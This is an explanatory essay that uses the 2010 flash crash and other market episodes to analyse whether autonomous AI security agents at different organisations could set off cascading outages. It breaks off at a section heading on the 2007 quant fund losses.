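# Could automated security agents set off a chain reaction? The 2010 flash crash as a comparison

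## What the comparison claims

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders, and US share prices fell steeply and recovered in about half an hour. Since at least 2013, writers on security have argued that programs defending computer networks could react to one another in a similar way, so that one mistaken defensive move causes outages at many organisations. The argument predates today's language models, but it applies to more systems now that some companies let AI agents take defensive action without waiting for a person.

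Suppose a payments company runs its service at a cloud provider. The provider's security agent, a program that uses a language model to investigate alerts and can take defensive action, blocks the service by mistake. The shops that depend on the service have software that switches to a backup when the main route fails (engineers call this failover), so within seconds their traffic moves to a second provider. The agent there detects thousands of requests a second from addresses that sent almost none a minute earlier. This looks much like a denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server, so the agent blocks the whole range of addresses, including some unrelated customers who share it. The shops and these customers all look for another route, and a larger surge reaches a third provider. Many shops can no longer take payments, even though no one attacked anything and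 every block after the first was based on a defensible reading of the traffic.

### What automated responders do

Security teams have long used automated responders, programs that act on a system by themselves when some trigger occurs. The simplest are playbooks, which *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) describes as hard-coded rules that script a response to a trigger or a combination of triggers. A playbook might lock an account after ten failed logins in a minute. More ambitious systems date back to at least 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest whose finalists had to build systems that found and corrected software flaws in real time with no human help. The book *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) proposes an agent that would run on the system it defends, diagnose what it finds, plan and carry out a response, and repair the damage.

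A cascade does not require sophisticated agents, since the trading programs of 2010 were closer to fixed playbooks. Language models let programs act in more situations and take more kinds of action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests that autonomous agents would have more flexible ways than fixed algorithms to exploit an unstable moment, or even to cause one deliberately.

Any responder can take only a fairly short list of actions. A response action is any change a defender makes to a live system, and many such changes affect people and programs outside the organisation that can observe the effect but not the reason for it.

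| Response action | What the defender does | What somebody else may observe |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an address | Refuses all traffic from one network address or a range of them | A partner that has gone silent, then a surge as the blocked users try another route |
| Throttling | Accepts only so many requests a second | A failing service, to which many client programs respond by sending the request again |
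| Isolating a machine | Cuts a computer off from the network | A crashed server, or a security sensor that an intruder has switched off |
| Revoking a credential | Cancels a password, key or login token | A burst of failed logins from programs that still use the old key, much like password guessing |
| Installing a patch | Replaces part of a program and often restarts it | A service that drops out without warning, or files that have changed overnight |

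Official advice tells defenders to look for much of what is in the right-hand column. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US government bodies and companies on defending their networks, asks organisations to monitor for high-volume bursts of activity and for disabled security tools. The advice is sound because automated intrusions produce those signs, but a neighbour's failover or quarantine of an infected machine can produce them too. A person who suspects this can telephone the neighbour to check, but a program can check only if somebody has given it a way to do so.

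### Local errors, common causes and cascades

The flash crash comparison is about chain reactions, which are only one of several superficially similar ways automation can fail.

An independent local error stays within the organization that made it. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a server on 1 August 2012. The software didn't register completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them again, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders felt the effects, but the loop ran inside one company. The security equivalent is an agent that isolates a hospital's scheduling server over a false alarm, meaning a harmless event that a responder treats as a threat or a fault. This disrupts the hospital for a morning, but no other organization's software reacts to it.

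In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a faulty part, update or behaviour. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Each crashed because it had loaded the same file, not because another machine had crashed. A shared source of information can also cause this kind of failure. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) gives the example of April 2013, when a false tweet from a hijacked news account cut share values by $136 billion within minutes because automated systems traded on the headline before anyone had checked it.

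An interaction cascade is a failure that spreads as one responder's action triggers the next responder's. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* puts the flash crash in this class and the false tweet in another, because in 2010 the participants behaved correctly given their inputs and amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. Judgements can also spread from one participant to the next. In what economists call an informational cascade, each participant rationally sets aside its own evidence and follows those who acted earlier, so a few early mistakes can establish a wrong consensus.

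The smallest clear example is from 2011, when, as Chiodo and Müller relate, two Amazon sellers let programs set the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 0.9963 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times its rival's. Both rules are sensible. The first slightly undercuts a competitor, and the second probably belonged to a seller with no copy in stock, who meant to buy the rival's copy after a sale and keep the difference. Together they multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266, every day. At that rate a price grows a hundredfold in about twenty days, and the book eventually reached $23,698,655.93. This is a feedback loop, in which each program's output changes the other's next input, and whether the price rises or falls depends on the two multipliers. Had the second seller charged 0.3 per cent over the rival's price instead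 of 27, the product of the multipliers would have been slightly below one and the price would have drifted down.

One way to tell a cascade from a common cause is to consider what would have happened without one of the participants. The other Windows computers would still have crashed in July 2024 if any one of them had been switched off, but the booksellers' spiral would have stopped if either had switched off its program. Real events can mix the two, since programs that all sell on one false headline also push down a price that other programs monitor. The difference affects which remedies work. Using more varied security products would have limited the damage from one bad update, but variety protects less well against a cascade, because agents from five different makers may all respond to a surge by blocking it.

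### From automated trading to automated defence

Caton's *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations* (2013), written for a conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives an early and fairly detailed version of the comparison. It discusses military networks and events too fast for people to follow. Caton set a rough threshold of 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster takes to notice danger in an opponent's move. He argued that when events happen faster than this, a defender has given up human judgement in advance and relies on what the designers expected to happen. His main example of this going wrong was the flash crash, in which, by his account, individually well-designed trading algorithms interacted to produce a collapse.

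Caton's explanation rested on work by Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events in systems of many interacting parts. Sornette uses the term "dragon-king" for an extreme event that differs in kind from the smaller events around it. Such events may arise where the parts of a system are very alike and strongly coupled, meaning that a change in one quickly forces a change in the next, and they do not need a large shock to start them. Caton pointed out that ordinary good security practice pushes networks towards that state, through measures such as standardised desktops and intrusion detection systems, centralised networks and automated responses. He also saw a dilemma in controlling such networks, because complicated interactions call for decentralised control while tightly coupled processes call for centralised control. He required automated responses to be able to tell hostile action from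 "natural emergent behavior", and the second cloud provider faces nearly the same problem when it sees a failover surge.

Caton offered this as conjecture. He had no measurements of defensive systems reacting to one another, and he thought nobody had established exactly how the flash crash came about. His scenarios also fit the present worry less well than his general argument does. He considered a closed military network of similar, tightly coupled systems likely to produce a dragon-king. He expected the automated defences used worldwide on the open internet to be diverse and only moderately coupled. He thought that setting was likely to produce "black swans", outliers that are statistically expected but individually unpredictable, and he warned that it would be hard there to tell the effects of military operations from everything else going on. The internet of 2026 may no longer be so diverse,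 since much of it runs at a few cloud firms.

Two years later Alexander Velez-Green, a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, applied the comparison to conflict between countries in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015). He imagined two countries whose cyber defences trace an intrusion to its origin and strike back automatically. Country A tries to steal information, B's defences attack A's networks, A's defences respond, and the exchange widens as new networks join in to replace those already knocked out. He acknowledged that hacking back was not US policy. The more lasting part of his argument is that people who notice the exchange could end it by standing their own system down, but whichever side stops first is exposed to attack by the other. To some extent, unconnected companies with no quarrel face the same problem, because the first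 to lift its block takes the full surge, which may turn out to be an attack.

In 2025 the comparison spread to AI agents of all kinds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the flash crash to illustrate feedback loops between agents, and stresses that competition forces such systems to run much faster than their overseers. IT Brew, a technology news outlet, applied the comparison to retail, where purchasing agents might all try to buy the same goods. It quoted Peter Atanasoff, managing director of the firm Scratch Marketing and Media, who said those marketplaces have nothing like a stock exchange's trading halts.

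The version closest to the chain of blocked payments is the fictional "Great Agentic Cascade" of July 2028, which opens Gideon Lichfield's essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*. Bloomberg ran the essay on 24 November 2025, according to Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, which hosts the text. In the story, a minor bug disables a major internet provider, and companies' agents automatically start up servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and throttle existing ones. Companies with their own machines switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of driverless cars pull over and block ambulances, while small investors' trading agents throw the stock market into confusion.

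Lichfield acknowledges that experts could quibble with the details, and some of the links are questionable. The first is a true interaction cascade, in which recovery agents act and security agents treat the result as an attack. The power cuts are less plausible, since servers that take over a job largely replace servers that have stopped doing it, so total demand need not rise by much. The cars are stranded because they have lost a service they depend on, as they would in any long outage, and not because they are reacting to anyone's defensive action. So only one step in the story, between cloud firms, fits the flash crash comparison. That step is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence on how often it would happen.

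### Four conditions

Put so that evidence can count for or against it, the comparison holds that automated defence could produce an interaction cascade across organisations if four things are true together:

1. The responders share a medium, such as internet traffic, a cloud firm's spare capacity or a common list of known threats, through which one responder's action reaches another.
2. One responder's action becomes another's evidence, so that a block or a shutdown in one place registers elsewhere as a sign of attack or failure.
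3. Most responders react in the same direction, adding to the disturbance instead of absorbing it.
4. All of this happens faster than people can intervene.

Without a shared medium, errors stay local, however many there are. If the medium exists but no responder treats another's action as evidence, organisations may still fail together through a common cause, but the failure doesn't spread from one to the next. Better information could most directly weaken this second condition. Lichfield mentions the idea of a universal identification system for agents. A cloud firm that could verify that an incoming surge came from a competitor's customers in failover would have much less reason to block it.

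A disturbance grows or fades depending on the direction of the reaction to it. In a market, buying when the price falls steadies it, while selling pushes it down further. In a network, a responder that adds capacity when traffic surges absorbs the surge, while one that blocks traffic passes the surge on. Caton traced the danger to uniform systems, and identical software would certainly tend to react identically. Different software could do the same, because blocking is the cautious choice for a defender who is unsure, and engineers may well write it into their rules independently.

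A chain reaction doesn't have to be as fast as the flash crash to go unchecked. The two booksellers' programs changed their prices only once a day, and any person could have stopped them, but the spiral ran for weeks because nobody was watching. Chiodo and Müller accordingly treat slow human reactions as only one reason why monitoring fails; people may also be unable to see the problem unfold. Outages across several companies are harder to fix because an engineer can lift her own firm's block in seconds but has no power over anyone else's. Even when all four conditions hold, the chain can still die out if each action sets off, on average, less than one other.

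### Why defenders are handing over the decision

The reason for delegating in late 2026 is the speed of attackers. CISA's alert of 30 November describes intruders who use language-model toolkits such as ARTEX and PentAGI to automate stages of a break-in. By then the agency had dealt with numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The toolkits let intruders work faster and attack more targets, but add no new techniques. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency considers the necessary protections unchanged but more urgent. On 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that the bureau wanted to help organisations "respond faster" (quoted in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). By 3 December the trade press had reduced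 the guidance to a demand for speed, as the title of Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) shows.

CISA asks organisations to designate "authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident", which most naturally means people carrying out steps they have rehearsed. It does not ask anyone to let a security agent act alone. The pressure to do that comes more from the industry. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that AI has brought the discovery and exploitation of flaws to machine speed, and offers a design for "governed, agentic defense" that uses the company's own products. PYMNTS's *AI vs AI* says defensive agents already sort alerts, isolate workflows and repair vulnerabilities without waiting for human approval, but this is a trade publication's generalisation and a poor guide to how many companies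 allow it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more guarded. The summary of its *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, but can still do a good deal with it. One obvious difference is that an attacker who crashes a server loses little, while the defender has to keep it running.

Even CISA's version, in which people remain in control, affects the conditions for a cascade. With preapproval, people make many of the judgements before the incident. A manager who agrees in October that staff may block any source above a certain number of requests a second is thinking of attackers, and probably not of a competitor's customers arriving in a failover in December. If many organisations base their playbooks on the same federal advice, they are also more likely to react in similar ways. CISA asks for testing, which should catch some of these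 problems, but a company normally tests a containment action on its own network, where no other organisation's responders can react to it.

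## 6 May 2010: how the flash crash unfolded

The flash crash was two crises in quick succession. The first hit a single futures contract in Chicago and ended shortly after 2:45 p.m. Eastern Time. The second hit individual shares and began as the first was ending. This sequence comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report released on 30 September 2010 by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Later disputes have mostly been about what started the fall rather than how it unfolded.

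### The E-mini and its order book

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. The two sides of a future agree on a price now and settle in cash at a later date, based on the index's level then. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) gives the value of one contract as $50 times the index, so with the index near 1,100 it was worth about $55,000. Its price moves in steps, or ticks, of a quarter of a point. A fund that owns billions of dollars of shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis and keep the shares, because a gain on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares. The E-mini's price usually moves first and share prices follow, because so many investors use it to hedge in this way or to bet on the whole market.

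All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, where an order book lists the open offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets a price and can wait in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at the best price already in the book. The exchange matches the best prices first and, among equal prices, the oldest orders. Everyone can see how many contracts are waiting at the ten nearest prices on each side, but not who placed the orders. No trader has to keep offers in the book.

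The number of waiting orders determines how far a sale moves the price. In the first days of May 2010, roughly 500 contracts were waiting at the best price on average. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100, another 500 at 1,099.75, and so on down. Selling 1,200 contracts at once uses up the orders at the first two prices and some of those at the third, so the market falls by half a point. If buyers want only five contracts at each price, the same sale uses up the orders at 240 prices, and the market falls by almost 60 points, or more than 5 per cent. The second market has less liquidity, which is the willingness of traders to buy or sell close to the current price.

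### A sale paced by volume

Share prices had been falling since the morning on bad economic news from Europe. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the staff report, that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers (Chilton, 2010). According to the staff report, buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

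At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but it was Waddell & Reed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable", since the firm had made similar trades for decades. But the firm used an unusual method, a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In another large sale within the previous twelve months, it had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

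A volume target is a reasonable precaution, because a seller who makes up only a small part of the trading should not overwhelm the buyers. But it relies on volume being a fair measure of how much the market can absorb, and volume also rises when the same contracts are resold. The first buyers of Waddell & Reed's contracts included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep their holdings small. These firms soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

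To see how much depends on the reselling, suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts every minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands several times within the minute before it reaches someone who wants to keep it.

| Minute | Program sells (5 changes of hands) | Total volume | Program sells (15 changes of hands) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
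| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

If each contract changes hands five times, the program's sales level off at a little over 1,600 contracts a minute, but if each changes hands fifteen times, sales keep growing. With *m* changes of hands, every contract of volume in one minute leads to 0.09 × *m* contracts of extra volume in the next, so the threshold is about eleven changes of hands, where 0.09 × *m* equals one. The program follows the same rule in both cases, and its designers could have tested it thoroughly in a market where contracts changed hands five times and found nothing wrong.

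The fall steepened at about 2:42. By the staff's account, high-frequency traders had built up holdings of about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them into the same falling market as the program. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but their net purchase was only about 200, or one for every 135 traded. All of those trades count towards the volume that a volume target is based on. By 2:45:28 buy orders in the whole book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's depth and little more than twice the usual number at the best price alone.

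Heavy message traffic alone does not produce this result. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) compared the afternoon of 6 May 2010 with that of 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for messages up to the time they wrote. Markets were under similar stress on both days, and the largest burst of messages came in 2011. Prices followed much the same path between 2:15 and 3:15, except that the sudden plunge and rebound occurred only in 2010.

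### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software is designed to pause trading before a chain of stop orders can move the E-mini by more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

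The E-mini reopened at 2:45:33. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified later that month that the highest bid at the reopening was 1,056.50 and that the market rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes. By 2:55 the contract had regained its level from before the plunge.

CME Group credited the halt with the recovery, saying the pause gave participants time to supply liquidity. The timing fits, although a single event can't show what would have happened without the halt. Aldrich and colleagues noticed a second change at nearly the same moment. Public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash, so traders were seeing stale prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have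 withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned when they could tell which prices were old. The researchers called this idea preliminary. The delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading, and the halt may have been needed before the data could catch up.

The two explanations suggest different remedies for automated defence. One is to halt everyone's actions briefly, which breaks a feedback loop. The other is to label bad data, which lets everyone keep acting but corrects the evidence they act on.

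### The second crisis: individual shares

The index was rising again by 2:46, but the most extreme prices in individual shares came after that. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Some Apple shares sold for almost $100,000 each.

Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had trading systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far or too fast, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. The firms later gave the regulators' staff sensible reasons for caution. The prices might have come from faulty data, losses or holdings might already have reached the firm's limits, and the exchanges might later cancel some trades but not others. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some firms also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some offered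 worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether.

Each pause protected the firm that paused, but the pauses came at about the same time and removed many of the buyers. Wholesale dealers, which normally fill many small investors' orders from their own holdings, began sending most of these orders to the public exchanges, where buyers were already scarce. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop orders, which added to the selling. With no serious offers left, some market orders reached stub quotes. Dealers had posted these offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote, and did not expect anyone to accept them.

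Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many of the affected orders came from ordinary investors. However, the staff found that over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level. This undid much of the harm, but the prospect of cancellation had given firms a reason to withdraw. For example, a dealer might buy a $40 share for $10 during the panic and sell it for $25. The purchase is 75 per cent below the earlier price and the sale only 37.5 per cent below, so the exchange cancels only the purchase. The dealer then owes a share it does not have and must pay about $40 to replace it. A firm that could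 not predict which trades the exchanges would cancel was safer not trading. Regulators later introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares.

This second crisis resembles automated defence more closely than the fall in the E-mini does. Waddell & Reed's program was built to complete a sale, and few security tools have a similar task. A dealer's safety limit works much more like a security agent. It detects abnormal conditions, cannot distinguish an attack or a fault from a neighbour's reaction, and responds in a way that does its owner little harm compared with the possible loss. The wholesale dealers' redirected orders also resemble traffic that moves to a second cloud provider when the first blocks it. In both cases, the load shifts to whoever is still accepting it, when accepting it looks most dangerous.

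Some of the pauses were probably a common-cause failure, with firms reacting separately to the same shock. Every firm could see the E-mini falling, and if any one of them had been absent, most of the others would still have reached their limits. Individual shares kept collapsing after the index had turned upwards, which is stronger evidence that the firms were affecting one another. By then the original shock was fading, and the lack of buyers explains the one-cent trades better than any fresh news does. The staff's evidence on firms' motives came largely from interviews, so it is hard to say how many paused because of the index and how many because other firms had already stopped trading.

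### What the fast traders did

The E-mini trades in one place, so researchers could examine every transaction. Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records for 3 to 6 May 2010, which identify the account on each side of every trade and give the time to the second. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers sorted them by behaviour because nobody in this market has an official role.

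To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and keep its holdings small. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute holdings could typically differ from that position by no more than 0.5 per cent of that volume. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts kept their labels on 6 May whatever they did that day, so an intermediary that panicked still counted as an intermediary. Among the other accounts, those that ended a day with net purchases or sales of at least 15 per cent of their volume counted as fundamental buyers or sellers. These were likely the investors with longer horizons.

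The 16 High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34 per cent of volume on the three earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded far more contracts than usual. Their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers' never went above 1,500. In the minutes before the low, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The intermediaries could take on at most a fifth of that gap. Others, probably including arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time, took most of the rest. This fits economic models in which sudden selling can crash a market without any news if it exceeds what intermediaries are willing to hold.

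The study's best-known finding is that the High Frequency Traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. For each second, the researchers related the change in these traders' holdings to price changes in that second and the twenty before it. They then tested whether the relationship differed between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of some two dozen coefficients differed significantly, about what chance alone would produce, but the Market Makers' pattern did change.

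Selling just before a price fell was normal for these fast traders. On the three earlier days, they made about 34 per cent of the sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price. Their share was 55 per cent of the last hundred contracts before the best buying price dropped, and 15 per cent of the first hundred afterwards. They were quick enough to take the last offers at the higher price, which economists call quote sniping. On an ordinary day this gains them a fraction of a tick at a slower trader's expense. On 6 May they traded in much the same way, but buyers did not replace the offers they took.

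The result is limited because the records cover only completed trades. They don't show who cancelled buy orders before anyone accepted them, and the loss of such orders was central to the crash. The regulators' staff also drew on an early version of the research, so it is not independent of the official account. Still, the result makes a malfunction among the fast traders unlikely. Someone who inspected each of their programs on 5 May would have seen the same trading pattern as during the crash the next day.

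### What started it

The first official inquiry into the crash found no evidence of a "fat finger" (a trader's typing mistake), hacking or terrorism, according to Compliance Week's report on the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Writers who apply the flash crash to security still often suppose that one small error set it off.

The final staff report identified the trigger as Waddell & Reed's sale of $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts in a market that was already short of buyers. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. On this account the trigger was not strictly an error, because the program carried out its instructions. The closest thing to a mistake was the decision to let a program sell that much with no limit on price or time.

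Waddell & Reed replied that its trades were a normal way of protecting its investors, and that more than 250 firms had traded the E-mini during the fall. The day after the staff report came out, CME Group called the trades a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. It said the firm accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in the question, since the crash had happened on its exchange, but the last figure agrees with the staff's finding that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the halt, which left about 40,000 to sell afterwards.

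The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume will fall below 9 per cent of the current minute's whenever volume is growing, and if volume doubles, its share is 4.5 per cent. A low share in those minutes is therefore compatible with the feedback loop that the staff described. The sales during the recovery are better evidence. The program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average before the halt. Afterwards it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six and a half minutes, or about 6,000 a minute, and prices still rose. The rate of selling therefore can't explain the crash by itself. The number of buyers also mattered, and buyers had returned after the halt. If CME Group is right, the program's selling was an ordinary transaction, made without error, that the market could not absorb.

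People even disagreed about what kind of orders the program had placed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never used orders that would execute at once, which would mean that it had waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who obtained the firm's trading data, found that about half were limit orders and half market orders.

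Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, emphasize a broken connection between markets. The E-mini and SPY follow the same index, so their prices should move together. When the E-mini becomes cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY or the underlying shares, so a large sale in Chicago draws on buyers in New York as well. They report "suggestive evidence" that this activity broke down, which left the seller to rely on whatever buyers remained in its own market. An article about the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that prices had moved out of line across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show the problem were the first to crash.

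This partly conflicts with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the disruption. Chilton described arbitrageurs moving to other venues and causing widespread disruption within minutes. Both accounts could be right about different moments. While arbitrage worked, it moved selling pressure from the E-mini into shares, which weakened the shares but relieved the E-mini. When arbitrage stopped, the pressure stayed in the E-mini and its price collapsed. The breakdown that Menkveld and Yueshen describe was not anyone's small error either. It also suggests that links between systems are not simply dangerous, because a link that spreads a disturbance can also share the load. An organisation that cuts a link to protect itself may leave the system on the other side to absorb the disturbance alone.

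The best candidate for a small cause is Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London whom US authorities charged in April 2015. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program routinely placed four to six very large sell orders, starting at least three or four ticks from the best selling price. It moved the orders when the market moved, so they stayed away from the best price and almost never traded. On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders came to between $170 million and just over $200 million, about a twentieth of the value of Waddell & Reed's sale, but they made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders in the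 book.

Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, roughly two minutes before the steepest part of the fall, so they were not pushing the price down during the plunge, although buyers they had scared off earlier may have stayed away. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted in the CFTC's civil case that he had contributed to the imbalance in the order book, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had cooperated.

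Sarao's admissions establish what he did, but not how much it contributed to the crash. Even the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, described the order-book imbalance as one of several causes and said only that Sarao had added to it. Aldrich and colleagues, who wrote before he pleaded guilty, thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. Using full order-book data timed to the millisecond, they found almost no relationship between imbalances at distant prices, where his orders sat, and later price movements. An expert for the government had argued the opposite. The answer depends on whether other firms' programs took signals from that part of the book. Those programs are secret, and Aldrich and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out.

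If the government is right, a fairly small act of deliberate deception helped start the crash. The security equivalent would be an attacker feeding false signs of trouble to defenders' automated systems, rather than an agent misreading a harmless event.

Aldrich and colleagues broadly supported the regulators' explanation that an unsettled market combined with the size and method of Waddell & Reed's sale to cause the crash. They also suggested that the market may have been close to a critical point, where any of the day's millions of actions could have set off the fall and nobody could have predicted which one. If so, a small error could have been enough on 6 May, although nobody has found one, and an order for 75,000 contracts might have passed without much notice on most other days. In their simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity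 to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

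## Two other market episodes: August 2007 and August 2015

Fast trading, similar reactions and protective pauses all played a part in the same half hour on 6 May 2010, so it is hard to tell how much damage each did. Two other episodes help to separate their effects. In August 2007, funds that had independently built similar portfolios lost heavily together over several days, slowly enough for managers to think overnight about their decisions. In August 2015, the trading halts for individual shares that regulators had introduced after the flash crash took effect more than a thousand times in one morning, and some of them probably prolonged the disorder.

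### Heavy losses in a calm market

The funds that suffered in 2007 were hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions) that chose shares by statistical rules. A typical one used models to find shares that seemed cheap, which it bought, and an equal value of shares that seemed expensive, which it sold short. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. When the whole market falls, the short sales gain roughly what the purchases lose, so ordinary market swings should hardly affect such a fund. But many of these funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 August and Wednesday 8 August, when the S&P 500 rose on both days. The following week, newspapers reported losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month at some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds.

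Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct what happened. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) does this by simulating a simple strategy on some 3,700 US shares. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. If share *i* returned *R*ᵢ yesterday and the average of all *N* shares was *R*ₘ, today's position in share *i* is −(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)/*N*. Suppose there are only three shares, and on Monday the first rose 3 per cent, the second did not move and the third fell 3 per cent. On Tuesday the strategy is short the first, holds none of the second and owns the third.

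This strategy makes money when the gap between the shares narrows, as it often does, because many daily price moves reflect only a passing shortage of buyers or sellers. It loses money when the same shares keep moving in the same direction, as happens when a large investor spends several days selling a portfolio. Khandani and Lo could therefore use it to detect such sales, whether or not any real fund traded exactly this way.

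| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy | The same with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage is the size of a fund's positions relative to its own money. At 8:1, a fund with $25 million owns $100 million of shares and is short another $100 million. The third column assumes 2:1 and the last column assumes 8:1, so the figures in the last column are four times as large. At 2:1, the strategy lost 6.85 per cent in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the variation in its 2006 returns, but it lost only 0.43 per cent over the whole week.

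Khandani and Lo estimated the 8:1 figure by assuming that managers had borrowed enough to keep up the returns their investors expected. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated average return fell from 0.57 per cent a day in 1998 to 0.15 per cent in 2006. A fund would have needed nearly 8:1 leverage in 2006 to match the return from 2:1 leverage in 1998.

### How one fund's sale became another's loss

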